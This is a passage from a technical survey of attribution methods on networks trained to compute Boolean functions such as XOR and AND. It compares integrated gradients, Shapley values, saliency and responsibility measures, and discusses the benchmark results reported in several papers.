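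The proof uses the reading of the multilinear extension as an average over random bits. At the point (t, …, t), each input is 1 with probability t, independently of the others. The slope for xᵢ is then the average effect of switching xᵢ on. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) writes it as a sum over the sets S of other inputs that might already be on:

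∂f/∂xᵢ = Σ_S t^|S| · (1 − t)^(n−1−|S|) · [f(S and i on) − f(S on)]

Integrating the weight of S over t gives |S|!·(n − 1 − |S|)!/n!. This is the share of the n! input orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before xᵢ, so it is the weight of S in the Shapley value.

Suppose each input arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. When xᵢ arrives at time t, each of the others has already arrived with probability t, and the order of arrival is completely random. Integrating over t averages over the arrival time of xᵢ. For XOR, x1 raises the output if the other input is still absent, which has probability 1 − t, and lowers it if the other input is present, which has probability t. The average effect of x1 arriving at time t is therefore 1 − 2t, the slope that cancelled above.

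Sun and Sundararajan show that the agreement between IG and the Shapley value extends to any start and end point, and to sums of a multilinear function and arbitrary smooth functions of single inputs. They also prove that if the two methods agree for every choice of start and end point, the function must have this form.

In an earlier network, the term 100·x3·(1 − x3) gave an irrelevant input a saliency of 100. The term's slope at x3 = t is 100·(1 − 2t), which integrates to 0 from t = 0 to t = 1, so IG between corners removes the error completely. From a baseline of ½, however, the term falls from 25 to 0 along the path, so IG gives x3 a score of −25.

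### How the path lets errors in

A trained network is under no obligation to be multilinear. The converse proof by Sun and Sundararajan shows what happens when it isn't. For two inputs and the path from (0,0) to (1,1), their argument gives

IG2 = F(0,1) − F(0,0) + (the integral of ∂²F/∂x1∂x2 over the triangle above the diagonal)

The second derivative in this formula measures how much one input changes the slope of the other. Its integral over the whole square is F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0), which is −2 for every exact fit of XOR. The truth table therefore determines the total interaction, but how it is distributed over the square depends on the network. If a share p of the interaction lies above the diagonal, the scores at (1,1) are (2p − 1, 1 − 2p). The multilinear extension spreads the interaction evenly, so p is ½ and both scores are 0.

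To put all of it above the diagonal, pass each input through its own ramp before it reaches an exact fit of XOR such as the textbook network:

r1(x1) = 2·ReLU(x1) − 2·ReLU(x1 − ½)
r2(x2) = 2·ReLU(x2 − ½)

In the first half of the path, r1 rises from 0 to 1 while r2 stays at 0, so the output rises from 0 to 1 and integrated gradients attributes the whole increase to x1. In the second half, r2 rises while r1 stays at 1, so the output falls back to 0 and the method attributes the whole decrease to x2. The scores are (1, −1). Exchanging the ramps gives (−1, 1). Both networks fit XOR exactly, and the Shapley value is (0, 0) for both.

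The error can also reach an input that the truth table ignores. Add a third input to the multilinear extension:

F(x1, x2, x3) = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 + c·x1·x3·(1 − x3)

The last term is 0 at all eight corners. It equals c·x1·x3 − c·x1·x3², and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple rule for scoring such products from a baseline of zeros. IG divides the value of a product in proportion to the powers of its variables. When x1 and x3 are both 1, the scores from the last term are:

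| | x1 | x3 |
|---|---|---|
| c·x1·x3 | c/2 | c/2 |
| −c·x1·x3² | −c/3 | −2c/3 |
| Total | c/6 | −c/6 |

So the irrelevant input x3 gets a score of −c/6, and the score of x1 rises by c/6. With c = 6, the scores at (1,0,1) are (2, 0, −1) instead of the correct (1, 0, 0).

Checking completeness cannot reveal this, because the extra term is 0 at both ends of the path and so its scores sum to 0, whatever their individual values. In the example, the inputs' scores add up to 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a sanity check on the method's accounting, and users can check their approximation of the integral with it, but it tests only the sum of the scores.

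The leak has a worse effect at inputs where XOR's own scores cancel to zero. At (1,1,1), the multilinear part contributes (0, 0, 0), so the total attribution is (c/6, 0, −c/6). For any nonzero c, however small, the irrelevant x3 then ties with x1 in absolute value and ranks above x2, even though flipping x2 would change the output.

The source of the leak is easiest to see in AND, which has no third input. In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) compare the two methods on x1·x2². With a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, baseline Shapley gives each input 1/2, while IG gives x1 1/3 and x2 2/3. On bits, x1·x2² is the same function as AND, and so is x1^100·x2, which resembles an example of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn. For x1^100·x2, IG gives x1 100/101. They find this split equitable because x1 enters the product 100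 times. That is reasonable for a real-valued function, but on bits x1^100 and x1 are the same.

### How small the disturbance can be

The examples so far change the network visibly between the corners. With c = 6, the extra term reaches 1.5 at x1 = 1 and x3 = ½. A much smaller one is enough:

δ · sin(2πm·(x1 − x3))

where m is a whole number. At the corners x1 − x3 is −1, 0 or 1, so the term is 0, and elsewhere it never exceeds δ in size. On the path from zeros to x1 = x3 = 1 the two inputs are always equal, so the term is 0 along the entire path. But its slopes there are 2πmδ for x1 and −2πmδ for x3, and these are its contributions to the scores. With δ = 0.01 and m = 50, the outputs change by at most 0.01 and the scores by 3.14. Inspecting the outputs along the path would reveal nothing.

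The axioms behind IG allow all of this. One of them, usually called dummy, requires a score of 0 for any input the network doesn't depend on. The networks in these examples depend on x3, though not at the corners, so the axiom doesn't apply.

The axioms also constrain XOR's scores less than Sundararajan and colleagues originally thought. They claimed, based on a cost-sharing theorem, that averaging slopes along a path is the only approach that satisfies a short list of axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues showed this is false. In cost sharing, higher demand never lowers the total cost, but a network's output can fall as an input rises, as it does in XOR. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if the output never decreases from the baseline to the input. XOR's output rises and then falls between (0,0) and (1,1), so the new axiom does not directly limit the scores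 in that row.

### How far trained networks stray

Hand-built disturbances don't show how much a trained network leaks. The closest measurement comes from Feng and colleagues, who generated 10,000 noisy examples from known formulas with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 2. They fitted ReLU networks to these examples and compared IG with baseline Shapley at 100 points, using the centre of the range as the baseline. The two methods agree exactly on the first formula, a sum of functions of single inputs, and they did not differ substantially on the network fitted to it. For a second formula, which had interactions, the differences were not much larger on the fitted network than on the formula itself.

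That result is reassuring for data that fill the input space, but a truth table contains only its corners. Sarpong and Commey warn that the straight path from a baseline can leave the region covered by the training data, where nothing constrains the gradients. They suggest that a path inside that region would avoid the problem. But if a network has trained only on corners, every path from one corner to another leaves the data immediately.

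For Boolean functions, one of the arguments for IG becomes an argument against it. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the Shapley value evaluates a network on mixtures of the input and the baseline, which may be unlike anything in its training data. For an image, half a photograph on a black background is indeed strange. But for a Boolean function with a corner as its baseline, every mixture is a row of the truth table. As *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes, baseline Shapley uses only the values at the corners, so all exact fits of the same function get the same scores.

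They also objected that the exact Shapley value takes too much computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, which can be switched from their baseline values to their actual values in 10,000! different orders. A network with twelve Boolean inputs has at most 4,096 mixtures of baseline and actual values, and one pass through the truth table evaluates them all. On such a network, the exact Shapley value would remove the leakage seen with IG, but it would still give XOR attributions of (0, 0) at (1,1).

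## What a correct attribution for an XOR input would be

Whether scores of (0, 0) for XOR at (1, 1) are a mistake depends on what an attribution is meant to show. Researchers who test attribution methods on Boolean functions have used at least four standards for a correct answer. These standards differ more on AND than on XOR.

### Four standards

The simplest standard counts an input as relevant in a given row of the truth table if it is decisive there, meaning that changing it alone changes the result. In "true AND false", only the false input is relevant. Tritscher, Ring and colleagues used this standard in *Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data* (2020) to test attribution methods on hand-written formulas. According to the University of Würzburg Data Science Chair's *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the standard adapts influence, the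 share of rows in which an input is decisive.

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues describe this relevance as a property of an input and the gate it feeds into. For a single gate, this is the same as relevance to the output, but in a longer formula the two can differ. In (x1 XOR x2) AND x3 at (1,0,0), flipping x1 changes the result of the XOR gate but not the output, because x3 keeps the output at 0. Below, an input is "decisive" if flipping it changes the final output.

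Another approach is to find sufficient sets of inputs, meaning sets whose current values guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, distinguish the smallest such sets from the maximal set, which contains every input that carries information about the output. At (0,0), either zero is enough to make AND 0, so {x1} and {x2} are both smallest sets and the maximal set contains both inputs. To test attribution scores, Schwenke and Atzmueller add inputs that have no effect on the output. All the inputs in a smallest set should score higher than these.

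Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an input's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before that input becomes decisive. An input that is not a cause of the output gets 0.

The Shapley value also needs a rule for absent inputs. The previous section set them to a baseline, but Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, use the version that averages over all their possible values. Let v(S) be the average output over the rows that agree with the given row on the inputs in S. For two inputs, the score of x1 is then

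½ · [v({x1}) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v({x1, x2}) − v({x2})]

Each pair of numbers in the table gives the scores of x1 and x2:

| Standard | AND at (0,0) | AND at (1,0) | XOR at (1,0) | XOR at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive inputs | none | x2 | x1 and x2 | x1 and x2 |
| Smallest sufficient sets | {x1}, {x2} | {x2} | {x1, x2} | {x1, x2} |
| Maximal set | {x1, x2} | {x2} | {x1, x2} | {x1, x2} |
| Degree of responsibility | ½, ½ | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
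| Shapley value | −⅛, −⅛ | ⅛, −⅜ | ¼, ¼ | −¼, −¼ |

AND at (1,0) illustrates the Shapley formula. The average output of AND is ¼. Learning that x1 is 1 raises the average to ½, and learning that x2 is 0 lowers it to 0. So x1 adds ¼ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which gives it a Shapley value of ⅛. The changes for x2 are −¼ if it comes first and −½ if it comes second, which gives it a value of −⅜. For XOR, learning one input leaves the average at ½, so the second input learned accounts for the whole change of ½ or −½. Integrated gradients (IG) gives the same scores when applied to the multilinear extension from a baseline of (½,½).

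In both XOR columns, every standard treats the two inputs alike. The table suggests that the correct attribution is harder to determine for AND than for XOR, although the usual worry is that nobody can say what it should be for XOR.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* describes benchmarks that use another standard, under which the correct features are those statistically associated with the target. This standard fails on XOR if association is measured one feature at a time, because neither input alone is associated with the output over the complete truth table.

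### Working out responsibility

Chockler and Halpern introduced responsibility because causation is usually all or nothing. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote is decisive, but it would be odd to say that no vote caused the victory. Five other voters would have to change sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each winning voter has a responsibility of 1 and each losing voter has 0.

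Flipping either XOR input changes the output in all four rows of the truth table, so k is 0 and both inputs have a responsibility of 1 in every row. The same is true of every input to a parity function with any number of inputs.

For AND at (0,0), flipping x1 alone gives (1,0), where the output is still 0. If x2 changes to 1 first, the output also stays at 0, but flipping x1 then changes it to 1. One other input had to change, so k is 1. This gives x1 a responsibility of ½, and by symmetry x2 has the same.

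For AND at (1,0), flipping x2 changes the output from 0 to 1, so x2 has a responsibility of 1. x1 gets 0 because it is not a cause under the definition that Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues use. The definition requires that changing the other inputs, in any combination, leaves the output as it was, and that changing them together with the given input alters it. x1 fails both conditions, since flipping x2 alone alters the output, and flipping both inputs gives (0,1), where the output is still 0. This matches common sense, because changing x1 from 0 to 1 can never change AND's output from 1 to 0. Without these two conditions, x1 would get ½, because it becomes decisive once x2 has changed to 1.

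Computing responsibility is intractable in general, but for formulas in which each variable occurs only once, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in time proportional to the formula's length. It works up from the inputs, counting the fewest flips that would change each gate's output, then works back down, counting how many other inputs must be flipped before each input becomes decisive. Take (x1 AND x2) XOR x3 at (0,0,0). Flipping x3 alone changes the output, so x3 has a responsibility of 1. Changing the AND gate's output would also change the final output, but this requires flipping both x1 and x2, so each has a responsibility of ½. For formulas with repeated variables, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues search the whole truth table.

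### Two measures called responsibility

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) defines a "responsibility index" that gives nearly the opposite numbers. It scores each input 1/s, where s is the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains the input. A sufficient set is minimal if no input can be left out of it. In XOR, the only minimal sufficient set contains both inputs, so each scores ½. In AND at (0,0), each input is sufficient alone, so each scores 1.

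The reversal comes from a duality that Létoffé and colleagues describe. Besides sufficient sets, they consider contrastive sets, whose inputs can change the output while all the others stay fixed. The minimal contrastive sets are {x1} and {x2} for XOR, but only {x1, x2} for AND at (0,0). Each minimal set of one kind shares at least one input with every set of the other kind, and when the sets of one kind are small, those of the other tend to be large.

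For Boolean inputs, the degree of responsibility in the table is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal contrastive set that contains the input, because the two conditions above, with k as small as possible, describe such a set. So Chockler and Halpern's measure is high when the output is easy to change, whereas the index of Biradar and colleagues is high when the output is easy to guarantee. In ten-input parity, every input scores 1 on the first measure and 1/10 on the second. In a ten-input AND whose inputs are all 0, every input scores 1/10 on the first and 1 on the second.

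With two inputs, this affects only the size of the scores. Both measures split the total equally between the inputs in every XOR row and for AND at (0,0), and both assign the entire total to x2 for AND at (1,0). From here on, "responsibility" means Chockler and Halpern's measure.

The Shapley value differs even from these shares. It gives x1 a score of ⅛ for AND at (1,0), although x1 belongs to no minimal sufficient set. Several papers treat such scores as a serious fault. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists nonzero scores for irrelevant inputs, and zero scores for relevant ones, among the ways Shapley values mislead. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a four-feature example in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest absolute score.

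These examples count against the Shapley value only when it is used to measure what the output depends on. The ⅛ is correct about expectations, since learning that x1 is 1 makes an output of 1 more likely to someone who doesn't know x2. Létoffé and colleagues argue that people who ask which features were important want to know how often a feature is critical instead. They propose setting v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and to 0 otherwise, as in the theory of voting power. The Shapley formula then gives (½, ½), (0, 1), (½, ½) and (½, ½) for the four columns of the table, which are the shares of responsibility.

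### What an ideal gradient would get right

Suppose a network's gradient matches the discrete derivatives at every corner, as the multilinear extension's gradient does. Saliency, the absolute value of each gradient component, is then 1 for decisive inputs and 0 for the rest.

On XOR, this agrees with responsibility at every corner. So if a trained network's saliency scores disagree with responsibility, the error comes from the extension the network has learned, meaning its behaviour between and around the corners.

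For AND at (0,0), the ideal gradient wrongly gives both inputs 0, whereas responsibility gives each ½. Better training cannot fix this, because a slope measures the effect of changing one input while the other stays fixed, and at (0,0) the output changes only if both inputs change. OR has the same problem at (1,1).

The gap grows quickly with the number of inputs. In a ten-input AND, 1,013 of the 1,024 rows have two or more zeros, and no input is decisive in any of them. The ideal gradient is therefore 0 for all ten inputs in those rows, whereas responsibility gives each of a row's z zeros a score of 1/z. On ten-input parity, the ideal gradient is right in all 1,024 rows. So if saliency does worse on parity than on AND in a benchmark, local slopes as such cannot be the explanation, because the ideal gradient is right in more rows on parity.

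This result depends on the definition of XOR. Schwenke and Atzmueller's XOR gates are true when exactly one input is true, which differs from parity for three or more inputs. At (1,1,1), their gate outputs 0, and flipping any one input leaves two ones, so the output is still 0. None of the inputs is decisive, each has a responsibility of ½, and the ideal gradient is (0, 0, 0), just as it is (0, 0) for AND at (0,0).

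The zeros for AND are correct if attribution should identify decisive inputs, because no single change would alter the output. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues object to that standard. They argue that in "true OR true" both inputs are important, even though changing either one alone has no effect. Adding a third input that AND ignores strengthens their case. At (0,0,0), decisiveness gives all three inputs 0, so it cannot distinguish the two inputs that make the output 0 from the one that never has any effect. Responsibility gives (½, ½, 0). But ½ could mislead somebody who wants to know which single input to change, since the right answer is "none".

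A network can also match responsibility on AND for reasons that have little to do with AND's truth table. The function min(x1, x2) fits AND exactly. When the inputs are equal, software that splits the gradient evenly between them reports (½, ½). This is exactly the responsibility at (0,0). At (1,1) the responsibility is (1, 1), but the shares are still equal. At (1,0) the gradient is (0, 1), which also matches the responsibility. Judged by responsibility, this network does better than the ideal gradient, although its slopes at (0,0) do not match the discrete derivatives, which are both 0.

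Responsibility, like saliency, has no sign, so a high score on XOR cannot reveal slopes in the wrong direction, such as those of the textbook XOR network.

A benchmark could separate the two sources of error with two comparisons. The difference between a network's gradients and the discrete derivatives measures the error that the learned extension adds. The difference between the discrete derivatives and responsibility measures what any purely local method must miss. Calculating this second difference requires only the truth table.

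### When sharing relevance is a mistake

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues suggest that on formulas with XOR, the gradient "spreads relevance across multiple inputs", including some that are not decisive. Spreading relevance can be correct. For XOR alone, x1 and x2 should get equal shares in every row, and a method that gave all the relevance to one of them would be wrong.

An attribution is faulty when it gives relevance to inputs that don't affect the output. The University of Würzburg Data Science Chair's *XAI Evaluation Datasets*, published with the test by Tritscher and colleagues, make it possible to check for this. Each dataset has twelve inputs and a row for each of their 4,096 possible combinations, with a column that lists the relevant inputs for that row. In the XOR dataset, the output depends only on the first two inputs, so the other ten should always get 0. Suppose a method gives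 the first two a score of 1 each and the others 0.1 each. It ranks the inputs correctly, but a third of the total relevance goes to inputs that have no effect.

In longer formulas, the inputs that matter change from row to row. The responsibilities for (x1 XOR x2) AND x3 include:

| Row (x1, x2, x3) | Output | Responsibility of x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0,1) | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1,1,1) | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
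| (1,0,0) | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| (1,1,0) | 0 | ½, ½, ½ |

A method that always gave each input a third of the relevance would be right in the first and last of these rows. At (1,1,1) it would give x3 a third too much, and at (1,0,0) it would give two thirds of the relevance to inputs with no responsibility. We therefore have to check which inputs received relevance in which rows to know whether a gradient spreads it wrongly, because an average over the table doesn't show this.

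### Each method has its own neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight common attribution methods all approximate the model near the input by a linear function and report its weights. The methods give different answers because they differ in which nearby points they use and in how they measure the fit.

Occlusion sets one input at a time to 0 and records the change in output. LIME sets random groups of inputs to 0 and fits a linear model to the results. KernelSHAP does the same with weights that produce Shapley values.

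| Method | Points used around the input x |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | x plus normal noise that shrinks to nothing |
| SmoothGrad, C-LIME (a variant of LIME) | x plus normal noise of a fixed size |
| IG, baseline of zeros | the straight line from zeros to x |
| Gradient × input | the last stretch of that line, next to x |
| Occlusion | x with one input set to 0 |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | x with any group of inputs set to 0 |

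SmoothGrad illustrates the argument. If the linear function's weights w are chosen to minimise the average squared distance between w and the model's gradients at noisy points around x, then w is the average of those gradients, which is SmoothGrad's score. As the noise shrinks to zero, this average becomes the gradient at x.

Saliency with absolute values does not fit the scheme because its weights are never negative, so it cannot reproduce a model with negative weights. DeepLIFT does not fit either, because two networks that compute the same function can get different DeepLIFT scores.

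From this account, Han and colleagues derive what they call a no free lunch theorem. They prove that for any linear explanation that fits the model well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least as great as the largest error of the best linear function over the whole input space. To prove this, they find the input where the explanation's error is largest and build a neighbourhood that includes it.

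Any linear formula for XOR must be off by at least ½ in some row of the truth table, because the two sums that rule out an exact formula, 0 and 2, differ by 2. For AND, the corresponding sums differ by only 1, and the smallest possible worst error is ¼. At the corner (1,0) of XOR, the ideal gradient (1, −1) corresponds to the linear function x1 − x2. This function gives the right output at (1,0) and after either single flip, but at (0,1), where both inputs have changed, it gives −1 instead of 1.

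The same calculation explains much of the disagreement between the standards. For AND at (0,0), the ideal gradient predicts an output of 0 everywhere, which is right in the three rows within one flip of (0,0) and wrong at (1,1). Decisiveness depends only on single flips, so the prediction is perfect by that standard. Responsibility and sufficient sets also depend on the output at (1,1), and by those standards both inputs matter.

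For binary inputs, Han and colleagues call methods based on continuous noise "invalid" and recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. Their guiding principle is that if the model is itself linear, a good method should recover it. For example, the one-input network 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x) computes the identity function on bits. At x = 1 its gradient is 0, whereas occlusion recovers the correct weight of 1.

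Gradient-based attribution on XOR is better described as unreliable than invalid. A trained network's gradient can correctly predict the effect of every single-bit flip, but the truth table doesn't guarantee that it will.

The recommended methods, as Han and colleagues define them, multiply each input by 0 or 1, so they never change an input that is already 0. At the corner (1,0) of XOR, occlusion gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0, although flipping either input would change the output. At (0,0) it gives both inputs a score of 0. Recovery of a linear model fails in the same way for any input whose value is 0. Binary noise therefore works for Boolean functions only if it can turn a 0 into a 1.

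Their experiments do not test the advice about binary data, because both datasets, on life expectancy and home-equity credit, have only continuous features. They do show that the best method depends on the test. The researchers perturbed the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much a network's prediction changed. When they replaced the features with zeros, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, IG and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. By the same logic, a benchmark that defines the correct answer by flipping bits favors methods that flip bits.

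### The case for the gradient

*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) defends the gradient and criticises judging an explanation by its accuracy over a neighbourhood. It objects that the result depends on how one defines and samples the neighbourhood, and that an accurate approximation can rely on the wrong feature. Suppose a credit model gives low scores to everyone from a certain ethnic group, and most people from that group in the data have low incomes. A linear approximation could then predict the model's scores well from income alone and make a biased model look fair.

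Truth tables have a similar problem if the neighbourhood is too small. If it contains only the rows (0,0) and (1,1) of AND, the formulas x1, x2 and ½·x1 + ½·x2 all fit perfectly. These rows cannot separate the two inputs, so equal scores would come from an assumption of symmetry. A complete table does not have this problem, because every input varies independently of the others.

Potyka and colleagues propose two requirements in place of accuracy over a neighbourhood. One, qualitative faithfulness, requires that slightly raising a feature with a positive score raises the output and slightly lowering it lowers the output. The reverse must hold for a feature with a negative score. They prove that the gradient of any differentiable classifier meets this requirement, and that no other method that meets it can give a score with the opposite sign to the gradient.

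Quantitative faithfulness concerns size. For a small change h in the input, the scores s must satisfy

C(x + h) = C(x) + h·s + e(h)

where C is the classifier's output and the error e(h) shrinks faster than h itself. Only the gradient satisfies this. The result is less surprising than it looks, because the requirement is the definition of a derivative in other words. Anyone who accepts it has already chosen the gradient.

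Still, the gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes to the inputs of a differentiable network. In the XOR network whose peak lies at x1 + x2 = 1.5, raising x2 from 0 to 0.1 at (1,0) raises the output, as the slope there indicates, although flipping x2 all the way to 1 lowers it. The slope would be useful if the bits arrived as voltages that could drift slightly.

For monotone classifiers, Potyka and colleagues prove the stronger result that a nonzero gradient has the right sign for changes of any size. A monotone network that fits AND exactly therefore never has a gradient of the wrong sign. No network that fits XOR can have this guarantee, because XOR is not monotone.

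They also show that for some non-monotone models on continuous data, no scores are right for changes of every size. Their example is a classifier whose output falls from 0.56 at x = −0.5 to 0.50 at x = 0 and then rises to 0.73 at x = 1. A single score at −0.5 would have to be negative for the change to x = 0 and positive for the change to x = 1. This problem does not arise with bits, because each bit can change to only one other value.

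All of these results assume continuous inputs. When inputs can only be 0 or 1, any scores satisfy the local requirements, because no other value lies close to 0 or 1. The global version of qualitative faithfulness still constrains the scores, because it covers the full step from 0 to 1. For decisive inputs, it rules out any score whose sign is opposite to that of the discrete derivative. The definition that favours the gradient on continuous data therefore favours the discrete derivative on Boolean inputs.

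Potyka and colleagues would probably not object. They think the gradient's poor reputation comes from discrete data, such as the presence or absence of a word, and suggest LIME as a natural extension to such features. Han and colleagues also recommend LIME, among other methods, for binary inputs.

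## Experiments on networks trained to compute Boolean formulas

Training networks on complete truth tables lets researchers test attribution methods on networks that make no mistakes. Several teams have done this since 2020, but none compared gradients with discrete derivatives, so evidence about learned gradients must come from the attribution scores they published.

### The first benchmark

In *Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data* (2020), Tritscher, Ring and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on their twelve-input datasets, an approach that later studies followed. They concluded that the methods "often fail to faithfully explain even basic relationships within categorical data".

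Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues report that the networks reached 100% accuracy. An explanation of a row counted as perfect if its k highest-scoring inputs were exactly the k relevant ones, a test known as top-k overlap. Most methods scored perfectly on a linear formula but did less well on formulas with nonlinear operators.

Schwenke and Atzmueller object that this benchmark handles redundant information incorrectly. For AND at (0,0), for example, neither zero counts as relevant. Top-k overlap also does not account for the size of the scores, so an irrelevant input may score almost as high as a relevant one without affecting the result.

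### 160 random formulas

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues extended this design in 2025. For each size from three to ten variables, they generated ten random formulas using only AND and OR and ten that could also use NOT and XOR, for a total of 80 of each kind. Every network had twelve inputs, so a formula with three variables left nine inputs that had no effect on the output.

For each formula, a network with six layers of 20 ReLUs was trained to 100% accuracy, and its output was then explained for all 4,096 rows of the truth table. Another passage gives the target as "0% loss". Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so the outputs may have matched the truth table only after thresholding.

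The correct answer in each row was the inputs' degrees of responsibility, which fall as more other inputs have to change before a given input becomes decisive. The measure of error was the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares two sets of shares. Let Pᵢ be input i's share of the total responsibility and Qᵢ its share of the method's total score. Then

Mᵢ = (Pᵢ + Qᵢ)/2

JSD = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ·ln(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ·ln(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

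where a term with a share of 0 in front counts as 0. The JSD is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical. It reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, if the method gives all the relevance to inputs with no responsibility. With base-2 logarithms, every value is 1.44 times as large. The paper does not specify the base, so the worked examples below use natural logarithms.

For example, the JSD is 0.13 if an explanation of XOR assigns a third of its relevance to the ten irrelevant inputs and divides the rest equally between the two relevant inputs.

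The JSD compares shares, so multiplying every score in a row by the same number does not change it. Slopes of half the right size, which theory predicts for some XOR networks, would therefore not worsen a method's JSD.

Averaged over the eight sizes, the published divergences are:

| Method | AND and OR only | NOT and XOR also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.036 | 0.048 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.062 | 0.090 |
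| IG | 0.065 | 0.088 |
| Shapley values | 0.147 | 0.218 |
| Saliency | 0.147 | 0.121 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.179 | 0.250 |
| Gradient × input | 0.410 | 0.337 |

B-ReX, the authors' own tool, estimates responsibility by masking groups of inputs. It had the lowest divergence at every size for both kinds of formula. Some of its lead comes from how the test was set up, because responsibility defined the correct answer and B-ReX was the only method compared that was designed to estimate it.

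B-ReX's lead narrowed as the formulas grew. With NOT and XOR allowed, its divergence rose from 0.021 for three variables to 0.072 for ten, and that of integrated gradients (IG) rose from 0.071 to 0.105. Saliency's divergence hardly changed, going from 0.128 to 0.122.

### Does XOR make gradients worse?

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues conjectured that gradient methods do badly on XOR because the gradient a network learns for it is partly interpolation. If they are right, gradient methods should be less accurate when the formulas can include XOR.

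As predicted, IG and DeepLIFT had a higher divergence with NOT and XOR at all eight sizes. Saliency had a lower divergence at all eight. If the kind of formula made no difference, a method's divergence would change in the same direction at all eight sizes less than 1% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain either pattern.

The saliency result is harder to reconcile with the conjecture because saliency uses only the gradient at the corner, which is what the conjecture is about. IG and DeepLIFT also depend on a baseline and on the network's behaviour between the baseline and the corner.

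However, an improvement in saliency doesn't prove that the gradients improved. Saliency diverges from responsibility partly because responsibility also credits inputs that are not decisive, and that part of the divergence would remain even if every gradient were correct.

For example, in (x1 AND x2) OR x3 at (0,0,0), only x3 is decisive, so an ideal gradient gives saliency scores of (0, 0, 1). The responsibilities are (½, ½, 1), because changing x1 and x2 together would also change the output. The JSD between the two is 0.22, even though every slope is correct. But in parity, every input is always decisive, so an ideal gradient has a JSD of 0 in every row.

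Allowing XOR could therefore lower saliency's divergence by making more inputs decisive, even if the network's slopes became less accurate. The effect depends on the formula. An ideal gradient differs from responsibility in two of the eight rows for both (x1 AND x2) OR x3 and (x1 XOR x2) AND x3. The error due to this difference can be calculated from the truth tables of the 160 formulas, but the paper reports only the total error.

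The comparison also mixes XOR with NOT. Negating an input reverses the sign of its slope, but the input still affects the output in a fixed direction, and saliency ignores signs. Since the formulas were random, some in the second group may contain NOT but no XOR. Separate results for formulas with and without XOR would test the effect of XOR more directly.

### Results on XOR alone

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues also repeated the earlier top-k test on four simple formulas. The numbers are the shares of rows in which a method ranked exactly the relevant inputs at the top:

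| Method | AND | OR | XOR | (x1 XOR x2) AND (x3 XOR x4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.992 | 0.986 | 1 | 0.638 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.958 | 0.806 | 0.826 | 0.734 |
| Shapley values | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.692 | 0.536 |
| Saliency | 0.842 | 0.742 | 0.684 | 0.774 |
| Gradient × input | 0.136 | 0.642 | 0.198 | 0.314 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0.006 |

The XOR column is the best available evidence that trained networks learn flawed gradients. Flipping either XOR input changes the answer in every row, and the other ten inputs never matter, so an ideal gradient would score 1. Saliency scored 0.684, which means that in nearly a third of the rows at least one irrelevant input had a slope as steep as an XOR input's. The network classified all of these rows correctly, so the fault lies in how it interpolates between Boolean inputs.

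This result supports the more cautious part of the conjecture, that a learned gradient may not represent the Boolean function faithfully. It doesn't show that XOR is a special case, because Saliency scored only slightly better on OR, at 0.742, and DeepLIFT did better on XOR than on OR.

XOR is also a harder test, because a method has to rank two inputs correctly in every row. Suppose each decisive input has an independent 83% chance of outranking all the irrelevant ones. Both XOR inputs then do so in 69% of rows. A two-input AND has two decisive inputs in one row, one in each of two rows, and none in the last. If that last row always counts as correct, the expected score is (0.69 + 0.83 + 0.83 + 1)/4, or about 0.84. These figures are close to the published 0.684 and 0.842, so the slopes for XOR need not be any worse than those for AND. The same calculation predicts 0.84 for OR too, but this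 doesn't fit the published result as well.

Saliency had the highest score on (x1 XOR x2) AND (x3 XOR x4), 0.774, ahead of DeepLIFT and B-ReX. This would be unlikely if gradients simply failed on XOR, since the formula contains two XORs.

It is harder to say how close 0.774 is to ideal, because that depends on what relevance means. If an input is relevant when it is decisive for the gate it feeds into, as Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues describe it, all four inputs are relevant in every row. An ideal gradient would then rank them correctly only in the quarter of rows where both XORs are 1, because in the other rows at least two of the four slopes are 0. If an input is instead relevant when it is decisive for the final output, an ideal gradient ranks the inputs correctly in three quarters of the rows, and in the remaining quarter no input is relevant.

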